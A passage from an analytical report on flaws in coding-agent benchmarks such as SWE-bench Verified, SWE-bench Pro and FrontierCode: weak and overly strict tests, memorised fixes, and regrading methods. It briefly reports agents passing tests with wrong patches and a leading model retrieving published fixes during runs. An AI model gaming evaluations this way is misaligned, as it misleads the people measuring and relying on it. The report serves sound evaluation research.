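PatchDiff generates tests for one patch at a time. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead added tests to the benchmark itself, so that they apply to every patch. It used GPT-4o to write new tests for each task, and two of the researchers reviewed the cases where a passing patch and the golden patch gave different results. They found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, all of which OpenAI had screened. On those 26 tasks, 92 of 584 passing patches were wrong.

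One task required Seaborn, another plotting library, to fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test removed values from both *x* and *y*. An agent's patch dropped the missing values from each list separately, which worked as long as the lists stayed the same length but crashed when only *x* had missing values.

*UTBoost* also corrected errors in the program that reads the test results, which exposed 79 wrong patches. Some of these overlapped with the wrong patches it had already found, and the total came to 169. The effect on scores was small, with the leading agent falling from 55.0% to 53.6%.

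A year later, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger correction, using GPT-5 to write tests in two rounds. In the first, the model wrote tests for lines of code that were related to the fix but that no test had run. In the second, it wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed all the tests so far, then wrote tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

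The tests from *UTBoost* rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. Since the patches were identical, the twentyfold difference must come from the tests. Li and colleagues' tests, which also build on deliberately altered golden patches, gave a result in between. They cover 211 tasks and lowered the scores of ten leading agents by 4.2% to 9.0%.

SWE-bench Pro has the same weakness. *SWE-ABS* strengthened the tests for 150 Pro tasks, and on 97 of them at least one patch that had passed the original tests then failed. The average score fell by 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified. The larger drop doesn't show that Pro's tests are weaker, because the Pro sample included only tasks that at least one agent had passed, while the Verified figure includes tasks that no agent had passed.

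### When a rejected patch is correct

All these methods treat the golden patch as the standard, but a golden patch makes many choices that the issue did not require. In one pytest task, the program crashed when it tried to display binary data. The golden patch fixed the crash and also shortened the displayed text to 42 characters. A generated test in *SWE-ABS* required the text to be no longer than 42 characters, so it would have rejected a correct fix that used a higher limit.

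The researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found new tests of this kind in 53, which they revised or removed before calculating the main results. They describe this as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that 53 is the number of affected tasks, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. That share remains unknown. The researchers studied 100 rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, but they were classifying errors and had no category for patches that were correct. Leaving out the 53 tasks lowers the false-pass share from 19.8% to 15.2%.

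Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. For example, 25 patches failed a Django task because they passed on a database password without converting it to text, and the new test used a number as the password. This is a defect only if Django is meant to accept numbers as passwords. The only change requested in the issue, at least as summarised in *SWE-ABS*, was to how the program passes on the password.

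Li and colleagues try to filter out overly strict tests automatically. They rewrite the golden patch in ways that preserve its behaviour, such as renaming variables, and discard any test that then fails. This catches tests that depend on how the code is written. It would not catch a test that enforces the 42-character limit, because renaming variables leaves the output unchanged. They rely on a language model to flag tests like that as too specific.

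*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) instead identifies wrong patches without using the golden patch. It studies SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks similar to those in SWE-bench. Models from two families judge each passing patch, and a patch counts as a false pass only if a concrete counterexample confirms the verdict. Two of the researchers checked 15 confirmed false passes without knowing the verdicts. One judged 10 incorrect and the other 12. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a careful reader would dispute a fair number of even the confirmed false passes.

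### Whether newer models produce fewer false passes

These studies each used different tests, so the rise in false passes from one to the next is little evidence that agents got worse. The leading agent at the end of 2024 lost 2.5% of its passing patches in *UTBoost*. Wang and colleagues put the false-pass share at about 11% in March 2025, and the leading agent at the end of that year lost 21% of its passing patches in *SWE-ABS*.

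An appendix to *SWE-ABS* reports results from a single set of tests, which the paper uses to rank models rather than to track changes over time. It gives scores before and after regrading for 29 models on mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold that lets the model work through a command line. The false-pass share is the drop in score divided by the original score. The table below shows this share for the full-size models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the scores converted to numbers of patches out of 500 tasks.

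| Model | Release | Passed the original tests | Rejected by the new tests | False-pass share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Nov 2024 | 116 | 32 | 28% |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 292 | 73 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2025 | 268 | 64 | 24% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | May 2025 | 324 | 95 | 29% |
| Claude 4 Opus | May 2025 | 338 | 85 | 25% |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | Aug 2025 | 325 | 82 | 25% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Sep 2025 | 353 | 81 | 23% |
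| Claude 4.5 Opus (medium reasoning) | Nov 2025 | 372 | 82 | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 (medium reasoning) | Nov 2025 | 330 | 92 | 28% |
| GPT-5.1-codex (medium reasoning) | Nov 2025 | 330 | 85 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Nov 2025 | 371 | 87 | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 345 | 87 | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning) | Dec 2025 | 359 | 75 | 21% |

The table omits Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's listed score of 10.2% is hard to reconcile with METR's sample, in which it passed more than half the tasks.

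There is no sign that the false-pass share rose. It was 26% for the four models from April and May 2025 combined and 24% for the six entries from November and December, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4o's 28% is based on only 116 patches, so the true figure could be between about 19% and 36%. The share fell from one generation of Anthropic's models to the next, but both rose and fell across OpenAI's.

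However, false passes became more common per task attempted. GPT-4o produced 32 in 500 tasks, and the models from late 2025 produced between 75 and 92, because they passed about three times as many tasks. METR's data on merge decisions have the same pattern.

The scaffold affected the false-pass share more than the model's age did. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's share was 23% on mini-SWE-agent but 14% on a more elaborate scaffold from Sonar, and Gemini 3 Pro's was 23% on mini-SWE-agent but 16% on live-SWE-agent. A series that mixed scaffolds could therefore show a rise or fall of 8 points even if the models hadn't changed.

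There is very little evidence on models before GPT-4o. *UTBoost* regraded patches from four models, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, run with the SWE-agent scaffold on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. It rejected 6 of their 213 passing patches, which is too few to compare models.

A constant false-pass share in the table could hide an improvement on easier tasks, because newer models also pass harder tasks, where wrong patches may be more common. Comparing models only on tasks they all passed would remove this problem. Memorisation could lower a model's false-pass share even if it hasn't become a better programmer, because a model that reproduces the golden patch from its training data will pass any test that the golden patch passes. Of 133 passing patches that Wang and colleagues used to compare test generators, 15 were identical to the golden patch, though short fixes can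 also match by coincidence.

### Regrading archived patches

A stored set of tests, run in the same environment, should produce the same result for a patch in any year, whereas a maintainer's judgment may change. The public SWE-bench leaderboard also archives the patches of most agents it lists, so when someone writes better tests, researchers can regrade old and new models by the same stricter standard.

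The cost is low. *SWE-ABS* spent about $2.50 per task, or $1,250 for all 500 tasks, writing the tests. After that, regrading more patches takes only computing time. *UTBoost* needed 300 hours on cloud servers to run its tests on the agents' patches.

The tests should not depend on the patches of particular models. Li and colleagues object that *UTBoost* can find a weakness only where an agent's patch exposes it. Tests built this way are good at catching the mistakes of the agents the researchers started with, but may miss new kinds of mistakes in later models. Measurements over time based on these tests could therefore show an improvement that did not occur. Tests that start from deliberately altered golden patches avoid this problem if the alterations resemble the mistakes later models make.

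The series in *SWE-ABS* ends with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Extending it would require patches that 2026 models generate with the same version of mini-SWE-agent. Regrading these patches with the stronger tests would be especially informative because the models' original scores are close to the maximum. The stronger tests are now public too, so later models may have seen them in training. Researchers would need to keep some tests private to check for this.

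## Memorized and faulty benchmark tasks: OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Training data contamination can raise a model's score by letting it pass tasks it could not otherwise solve, while tests that reject correct patches lower the score. OpenAI found both problems in SWE-bench Verified and later withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro as well.

### The February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified

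By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks were at fault for the remaining failures. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported.

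OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, choosing ones that o3 struggled with. At least 82 of these (59.4%) had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 audited tasks | Number of tasks | Share of all 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require implementation details that the description does not mention | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
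| Tests check features that the description does not ask for | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

In one task with the first flaw, a user wanted pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, to read type hints. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the original developer added in the fix. The task description never mentions this name, so a patch that reads type hints correctly but uses a different function name fails as soon as the tests start.

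A SymPy task has the second flaw. The function `nthroot_mod` solves *x*ⁿ = *a* (mod *p*), but according to the task description, it misses the solution *x* = 0 when *a* is divisible by *p*. The original pull request also fixed two other problems in the same function, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

Both flaws produce false fails. The audit was unlikely to find many false passes, because o3 would tend to pass tasks whose tests accept wrong patches. The audit's results therefore don't conflict with the evidence that many of the benchmark's tests are too weak.

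These findings are harder to reconcile with METR's side check, which found a valid patch among the failing ones for only 1 of 27 issues. The models in METR's study may have got these tasks wrong anyway, leaving few correct patches for strict tests to reject. If so, the same tests would reject more correct patches from stronger models.

Claude Opus 5 scored 97% in Vals AI's results, failing only about 15 of 500 tasks. It must therefore have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed tasks, which OpenAI had described as extremely difficult or impossible for even the most capable model or person. Either many of the flaws were less serious than the reviewers thought, or the model supplied details missing from the task descriptions, which it could have guessed from the project's conventions or memorized during training.

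### How OpenAI tested models for memorised fixes

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, from Django, requires a new parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. That information helped it pass, though it could have come from Django's public release notes rather than from the benchmark.

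OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every task: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The procedure had four steps:

1. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, golden patch and tests.
2. Over 15 turns, it tried to make the other model reveal details of the task. It could change the instructions and the question, and could write the opening words of the model's answer.
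3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific information the answer contained, from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 used the earlier answers to adjust its approach.
4. For each "strong" case, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the examples that the company published.

All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Given only the identifier of a Django task, Gemini returned the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. Claude named the file and function for an Astropy task and quoted four lines of code with the comment above them. GPT-5.2 received part of a sentence from another Django task and produced the two lines that the golden patch adds to the login code.

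Gemini's answer is stronger evidence than Claude's that the model had seen the fixed code, because it contains the corrected pattern. The golden patch deletes all the code that Claude quoted, so Claude could have learned it from any older copy of Astropy without seeing the fix.

OpenAI calls GPT-5.2's output the exact golden patch, but the model reproduced the right lines from memory and put them in the wrong place. The lines stop a login attempt when the username or password is missing. The golden patch puts them after the code that looks for the username under a custom name, such as `email`. GPT-5.2 put them before that code, so merging its version would have introduced a defect that stopped any program that passes the username as `email` from logging anyone in.

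OpenAI published these examples without saying how many tasks each model could reproduce. The examples show that contamination exists, but not how much it raised any model's score.

### The July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's test had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete golden patch. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation five months later. By then, the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

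OpenAI first used an automated filter to examine the instructions, tests and model attempts for each task, and it flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. These 286 then went through two separate reviews. In one, Codex-based agents ran tests and inspected the repository several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In this review, 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) were classed as broken. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and formed their own view before looking at the filter's analysis. They classed 249 (34.1%) as broken.

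OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between these two figures. The true share may be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter.

OpenAI sorted the flaws into four types. Overly strict tests, descriptions that leave out requirements, and misleading descriptions mainly cause correct solutions to fail. Tests that cover too little of the requested feature let incorrect solutions pass. The two reviews differed most on this last type. The engineers considered it the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), compared with 4.1% (about 30) in the agent review. Weak coverage lets hidden defects through, so an automated audit may miss many of the flaws that matter most for measuring the gap.

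A score of 80.3% means the best model failed about 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 105 of the 249 tasks that the engineers considered broken. Weak tests could explain up to 69 of these passes, but at least 36 were on tasks with a different main flaw. As with SWE-bench Verified, the model may have guessed or remembered the missing details. It may also have looked them up. Hyrax's *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026) describes an audit by the software company Cursor in which a leading model often retrieved the published fix during the run.

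OpenAI's models compete on both benchmarks, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people trust. It also drew its Verified sample from tasks that o3 had failed, so every flaw it found helped to excuse o3. But it reported contamination in GPT-5.2 as well as in competitors' models, and it publicly reversed its advice. Epoch AI, which does not sell models, also rates SWE-bench Verified as flawed.

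Datacurve separately audited SWE-bench Pro, but it has its own commercial interest because it makes a competing benchmark, DeepSWE. Datacurve says on its website that SWE-bench Pro's grader produced 8% false positives and 25% false negatives. VentureBeat, which gives the figures as 8.5% and 24%, reports that Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random and ran ten model configurations three times on each. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. On DeepSWE, the same method found 0.3% false positives and 1.1% false negatives.

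Thirty tasks is a small sample, and the judge may have missed defects. *SWE-ABS*, which used stronger tests, suggests that false passes are more common on SWE-bench Pro than Datacurve found. But if Datacurve's rates are right, the benchmark understates what good agents can do. In the earlier example of 100 patches, 60 sound and 40 faulty, about 46 sound patches and 3 faulty ones would pass at these rates, giving a score of 49% and a hidden-defect gap of −11 points.

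### Asking models for facts that the issue does not contain

OpenAI's examples show that models have memorized some tasks. Estimating how much they have memorized requires comparing their results on the benchmark with their results on tasks they are unlikely to have seen. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models the text of an issue and the name of the project, but no code or list of files, and asked which file contained the fault. A model that does much better on benchmark issues than on similar issues from elsewhere has probably seen the benchmark's issues or fixes before.

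In a second test, models had to rewrite functions that the researchers had deleted from a file. The researchers measured how many sequences of five consecutive tokens (short pieces of text) in the output also appeared in the fixed code. The table gives the results for the highest-scoring model on each test.

| Source of the tasks | o3 names the right file | o3 names the right file, leaving out issues that mention file paths or imports | Claude 4 Opus, overlap with the fixed code |
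|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% | 34.9% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 69% | 63% | 28.7% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 50% | 18.2% |
| Seven other popular projects | 55% | 47% | 13.9% |

When the issue gave no path, o3's accuracy was 20 points lower on newer issues from the same projects than on Verified tasks, and only 3 points lower still on issues from other projects. The age of the issue seems to have mattered more than its project, as one would expect if models remember particular issues and fixes.

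Factors other than memory could also explain the result. OpenAI had screened the Verified tasks for clear descriptions, which should make the faulty file easier to guess. Newer issues may concern files that did not exist when the model was trained. A programmer who knows Django well could also often name the right file without having seen the fix.

Liang and colleagues also gave models the code just before each changed passage and asked them to continue it. o3-mini reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7% of Verified tasks, the lowest share of any model tested, and Claude 4 Opus did so in 31.6%, the highest. Some matches may be coincidence, since many fixes are short and this test included no newer tasks for comparison. Within Anthropic's series, however, the share rose from 12.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus. If memorisation increases from one model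 to the next, it affects comparisons over time as well as individual scores.

More recent models also recall a great deal. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a model each issue piece by piece while human experts checked its answers for details it had not yet been given. They found signs of recall for more than 65% of the Verified tasks. This includes cases where the model named only the right file or function, which general familiarity with the project might explain. For more than 18% of tasks, the model recalled parts of the patch or the tests.

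### Disguising the repository

A model that recalls a fix might have solved the task without recalling it. To measure how much familiarity contributes to scores, Chen and colleagues disguised the repositories without changing what the code does. They reworded the issue, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions within files, and rewrote the code near the fault. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. Software translated the agent's actions back to the original names so the official tests could still grade the patch.

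GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT-5.1's from 44.6% to 36.2% and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite lost 14.4 points, but the researchers ran it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall. Renaming caused most of the decline, while rewording the issue had almost no effect. In one Django task, the agent produced the same patch with and without the disguise, but the disguised version took 217 actions instead of 37.

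One objection is that the disguise simply makes the code harder to read. Even to a developer who has never seen Django, `QuerySet` describes a set of database queries better than `LedgerSuite` does. To test this, the researchers applied the disguise to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model's solve rate was 17.27% both with and without the disguise.

This result supports the memorisation explanation, but it is based on about 19 solved tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise reduced GPT-5.4-mini's successes by 24%. The same percentage drop on the fresh tasks would have been four or five tasks, which variation between runs could easily hide.

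In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) checked individual tasks for contamination. They first tested whether a model had trained on a repository by showing it the start of rare but repeated pieces of code and seeing whether it could complete them. They then checked whether the benchmark's fix was still in the repository at the model's training cutoff. If both were true, the fix was probably in the training data. The method identified contaminated tasks well on three models with public training data.

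For the top ten submissions to SWE-bench Verified, removing the contaminated tasks lowered the success rate on tasks of one to four hours by more than 20% of its original value. The reduction shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025. One possible reason is that newer models have memorized more but depend less on memorization, because they can also solve more unfamiliar tasks. In that case, contamination inflated the early models' scores most, and real progress was faster than the scores suggest. However, many of the remaining tasks were kept because the project later removed or rewrote the fix, so they may differ in difficulty from the tasks that were removed.

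Model developers can check for overlap more directly because they have their own training data. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) compared its training tasks with SWE-bench Verified and found no matching identifiers, but considered this weak evidence because the two collections name their tasks differently. It therefore compared repositories and found only one in common, Flask, which supplied one task out of 7,500. A check like this would not reveal what data was used in the underlying model's earlier training.

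### Using tasks newer than the model

The simplest way to avoid memorised fixes is to use tasks created after the model was trained. *SWE-rebench* (2025) introduced a benchmark that keeps adding recent GitHub issues and runs every model with the same scaffold and instructions. Harbor, a platform for running benchmarks, lists 860 tasks in its leaderboard set, grouped by month.

AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* summarises the February 2026 results, in which Claude Opus 4.6 led with 65.3% on 57 fresh tasks, just ahead of GPT-5.2 with 64.4%. AI Productivity notes that the leading models scored around 80% on SWE-bench Verified at the time. Memorisation may not account for all of the difference of about 15 points, because the fresh tasks may also be harder.

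Scores on fresh tasks also vary a lot from month to month. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51.7% of January's 48 tasks, according to AI-Radar, and the same model scored 13.6 points higher in February. With so few tasks, chance can move a score by about 10 points either way. The February update also removed the limit of 80 steps per task and the worked demonstrations in the instructions. A trend based on each month's best score would therefore mix changes in the models with changes in the test. A sounder method is to run old and new models on the same tasks, all newer than either model's training data.

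*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes a similar benchmark, SWE-bench-Live, in which an agent sets up each task's environment and software confirms the task by running its tests. Agents solved far fewer of these tasks than of those in fixed benchmarks, particularly when the fix covered several files. The benchmark is easy to update because no person has to check the tasks. But the new tests can be too strict or too weak, just as the old ones can, and running them against the human fix does not reveal either problem.

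DeepSWE avoids public fixes. Epoch AI describes it as 113 tasks from 91 repositories, written from scratch and never submitted to the projects. The tests check behaviour instead of a particular implementation, and agents work without internet access. This design deals with memorisation, retrieval and strict tests, but people have to write each task and its tests by hand.

### How contamination can widen or narrow the measured gap

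An invented example shows why contamination matters for trends. A model attempts 100 tasks and passes 50. Maintainers would merge 25 of those 50 patches, so the gap between passing and mergeable patches is 25 points. A later model is no more skilled, but it saw 20 of the tasks in training and passes all 20. On the other 80 it performs like the earlier model, with 40 passes and 20 mergeable patches. The size of its overall gap depends on what it learned from the 20 tasks.

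| | Passed | Mergeable | Gap | Share of passing patches that are not mergeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Later model, recalls the merged fixes | 60 | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| Later model, knows only what the tests check | 60 | 30 | 30 | 50% |

The model's skill is the same in all three rows. If it has memorized the merged fixes, all 20 of those patches are mergeable and the gap appears to narrow. If it has learned only what the tests check, half of the 20 are mergeable, the same share as among its other passing patches, and the gap appears to widen.

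More generally, let *f* be the share of tasks that the model has seen, *g* the gap on unseen tasks, and *r* the share of seen tasks for which its patch is mergeable. If it passes every task it has seen, then

measured gap = (1 − *f*) × *g* + *f* × (1 − *r*).

Contamination narrows the measured gap when *r* is greater than 1 − *g* and widens it when *r* is smaller. With a true gap of 25 points, the threshold is 75%. Nobody has measured *r* for any real model, so we don't know whether contamination has made the published gaps too narrow or too wide.

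METR's data resemble the last row of the table, since the gap widened per task but not per passing patch. A real improvement in skill would also produce this pattern. Comparing results on seen and unseen tasks would help distinguish improved skill from memorization. In the example, the unseen tasks alone give the correct answer, since a gap of 20 in 80 tasks is again 25%.

Strict tests can hide a real improvement. Suppose that 20 of the 100 tasks have tests that reject every correct patch unless it uses some unstated detail. The earlier model writes sound patches for 5 of these tasks and a later one for 15, but the tests reject them all. On the remaining 80 tasks, each model passes 50, and 25 of those patches are mergeable. A study that sends only passing patches to maintainers finds no change. If we also count the sound patches that the tests rejected, the earlier model has 30 sound patches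 and the later one has 40, so the gap between apparent and actual success falls from 20 points to 10.

Suppose a third model is no more skilled than the second but has learned the unstated details in training. Its 15 sound patches on the strict tasks would pass, so it would score 65%, compared with the second model's 50%. The benchmark would then show no gain from the first model to the second, which was more skilled, and a 15-point gain from the second to the third that came only from details learned in training.

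## FrontierCode and other benchmarks graded on maintainers' requirements

METR paid maintainers to read every patch, which is expensive and has to be repeated for each new model. In newer benchmarks, experts list once what an acceptable solution must do, and software checks any number of patches against that list. A fixed list doesn't change over the years as a reviewer's standards might, but it misses any fault nobody thought to include.

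### How FrontierCode grades a patch

FrontierCode is a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source developers built from the projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The agent receives the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style, and a short task description about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro. It has to infer the rest from the code, as a human contributor would.

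Each task has a list of weighted criteria, which are either blockers or non-blockers. Blockers are requirements that a maintainer would insist on before merging, while non-blockers cover matters such as readability that would not necessarily delay the merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets. The pass rate is the share of patches that meet every blocker.

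The score and the pass rate are usually close. On the full set of tasks, Cognition gave Claude Sonnet 5 a score of 53.8% and a pass rate of 57.6%. Patches that cleared the blockers therefore averaged about 93% of the available points. Failed blockers accounted for about 42 of the 46 points the model lost.

Ordinary tests check whether the patch solves the problem without breaking existing functions. Shell commands check that the project still builds and follows its formatting rules. The other checks are less common.

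On open-ended tasks, a fixed test can fail a good solution just because it uses a different function name, as the `get_annotation` test did in SWE-bench Verified. Cognition's mutagent tool uses a language model to edit the tests or application code to match the names and wording in the agent's solution, then runs the tests as usual. This should prevent many false fails, but it could also create false passes if an edit happens to repair or bypass a fault in the patch.

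The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code, where they must fail. A test that passes there cannot be detecting the problem. This requirement is fairly weak, however, because a test that calls a newly added function will fail on the unfixed code whatever result it expects.

Scope limits set which files a patch may touch and how many lines it may change. In some tasks, a language model checks that the edit stays within a particular function. A language model also rates the patch's code quality against a written instruction, and the patch meets this criterion if the rating reaches a set threshold.

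The maintainers tested their own criteria for flaws before anyone used them. For each task, the author wrote a lazy or wrong solution that should fail and an unusual but valid one that should pass. Devin searched for more loopholes, and a Cognition researcher reviewed the final version.

### A patch that works and still fails

One task is from jsonschema, a C++ project. The agent must add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings to standard error (the channel programs use for error messages) with the prefix `warning:`, whether or not the user has asked for detailed output. It must then use this function for every warning in the program.

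Some warnings are several lines long. The maintainer wanted a single call to cover the whole message, as in this shortened version:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function only for the first line:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

`std::cerr` is the C++ name for standard error, so the two versions print the same text in the same place, and no test of the program's output can distinguish them. The model's version still fails a blocker and scores zero because it relies on `LOG_WARNING()` always writing to standard error. If a developer later redirected warnings to a log file, the first line would go to the file and the second would still appear on the screen.

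The maintainer has a good reason to object, but the patch contains no hidden defect in the sense used here, since users get the behaviour they asked for. The agent arguably did not finish the job, because the description asked for the function to be used for every warning, but the omission does not affect the program today. This patch counts as a failure in FrontierCode's pass rate, just as one that crashes does.

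### The first scores

The 150 tasks form three nested sets: Diamond (the hardest 50), Main (the hardest 100) and Extended (all 150). Cognition ran each model five times at every available level of reasoning effort and reported its score at the best level. Claude Opus 4.8 led in June 2026, scoring 13.4% on Diamond, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 4.7%.

Because the sets are nested, subtraction gives approximate scores for the middle and easiest thirds. These scores would be slightly off if a model did best at different effort levels on different sets.

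| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond (hardest 50) | 13.4% | 3.8% |
| Main (hardest 100) | 34.3% | 16% |
| Extended (all 150) | 51.8% | 37% |
| Middle 50, calculated | about 55% | about 28% |
| Easiest 50, calculated | about 87% | about 79% |

When the benchmark appeared, the best model had nearly solved the easiest third of the tasks, and Kimi K2.6, the best open-source model, was not far behind. Most of the room for improvement was in the other 100 tasks.

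### Three versions in a few months

On 30 June, Cognition's *Claude Sonnet 5 is now available in Devin* (2026) reported that Sonnet 5 outperformed Opus 4.8 on FrontierCode and warned that coming adjustments might change the ranking. The adjustments did change it, and Opus 4.8 is ahead again in the version 1.1 results in Cognition's *Kimi K3 is now available in Devin*.

| Model | First version, Extended | Version 1.1, Extended |
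|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.8% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | | 56.7% |
| Kimi K3 | | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 60.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | | 64.9% |

Opus 4.8's score rose 7.8 points when the benchmark changed to version 1.1, almost twice the gap between it and Opus 5 on that version. Comparing the 51.8% that Opus 4.8 scored in June with the 63.6% that Opus 5 scored later would show a rise of 11.8 points, two thirds of it due to the revision. Applying the same correction to every model would not solve this, because Sonnet 5 gained only 2.4 points.

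According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition now gives a score of zero to any run flagged for unfair internet use, such as consulting a source that contains the solution. That rule can only lower scores, so some other change must have raised them. Models also run in different scaffolds, either Claude Code, Codex, mini-SWE-agent or Devin.

Later models have changed the top score on version 1.1 very little. Cognition's *GPT-6 Astra is now available in Devin* (2026) reports that Astra scored within 0.4 points of Fable 5 on Extended, and Cognition reports 60.5% for Gemini 4 Argon. On the harder Main set, LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*, which copies most of its figures from Cognition's leaderboard data, listed Claude Opus 5.5 first in early October with 54.6%. Opus 5 had 53.4% and Astra 53.3%. Differences of about a point on 100 tasks are too small to rank models.

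Cognition's public leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0, which Epoch AI lists as a separate benchmark. The new scores can extend the earlier series only if Cognition reruns older models under the new rules.

Latent Space (2026), a newsletter whose editor, Swyx, is a credited contributor to FrontierCode, reports that older models' progress on the easiest tier of the benchmark's first version accelerated sharply towards December 2025. This is good evidence that models became better at meeting maintainers' requirements on easier work, but it doesn't show whether they improved faster or slower at passing tests.

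### How far to trust Cognition's grades

Cognition has a commercial interest in the results. It quotes FrontierCode when it announces new models in Devin, and its announcement of Gemini 4 Argon put the score next to a temporary 75% discount. Its own model, SWE-2, is also on the leaderboard and ranked seventh on Main in October. The tasks are private, which protects them from contamination but prevents outsiders from checking the grades. Cognition does offer the evaluation to other model developers.

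The main accuracy claim is also ambiguous. Lu and colleagues first say that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false-positive rate than SWE-bench Pro. Later they say that it produces 81% fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks, a term they define to include false negatives.

For hidden defects, it matters whether the 81% reduction applies to false passes or to all errors. Suppose an older benchmark gets 33 of 100 verdicts wrong, with 8 false passes and 25 false fails. Cutting false passes by 81% would leave one or two, but cutting all errors by 81% would leave about six. All six could be false passes, which would mean only two fewer wrong patches accepted than before.

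Silas Alberti, one of FrontierCode's creators, says in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* that "we trust no eval". Cognition's engineers instead try each new model for a day on real work and ask whether they would keep the code.

### SWE-Gate: two sets of tests for the same patch

FrontierCode combines faults in behaviour with objections to style. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests one kind of requirement on its own. It has 303 tasks in 75 Python repositories, and each task has one set of tests for the reported problem and another for a requirement taken from real code review.

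The researchers collected reviewers' comments on merged pull requests. They dropped requests about formatting, naming and documentation, and any that were too vague to test. A language model then transferred each remaining requirement to a suitable place in another repository, injected a bug there, and wrote two sets of tests and two reference fixes. One fix had to pass both sets of tests. The other had to solve the reported problem but violate the requirement, showing that a fix could solve the problem without satisfying the reviewer. The researchers inspected all the final tasks by hand.

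In one task, a program that exports tables to the format used by the statistics package Stata silently accepts data types that the format cannot store. A patch passes the functional test if it raises an error, but it meets the review requirement only if the error message names the unsupported type.

He and colleagues ran four models on mini-SWE-agent, once with the requirement stated in the instructions and once without it. The gap below is the percentage of all 303 tasks in which the patch passed the functional tests but failed the requirement.

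| Model | Passed functional tests (requirement stated) | Passed both | Gap | Share of passing patches that violated the requirement | Gap when the requirement was not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
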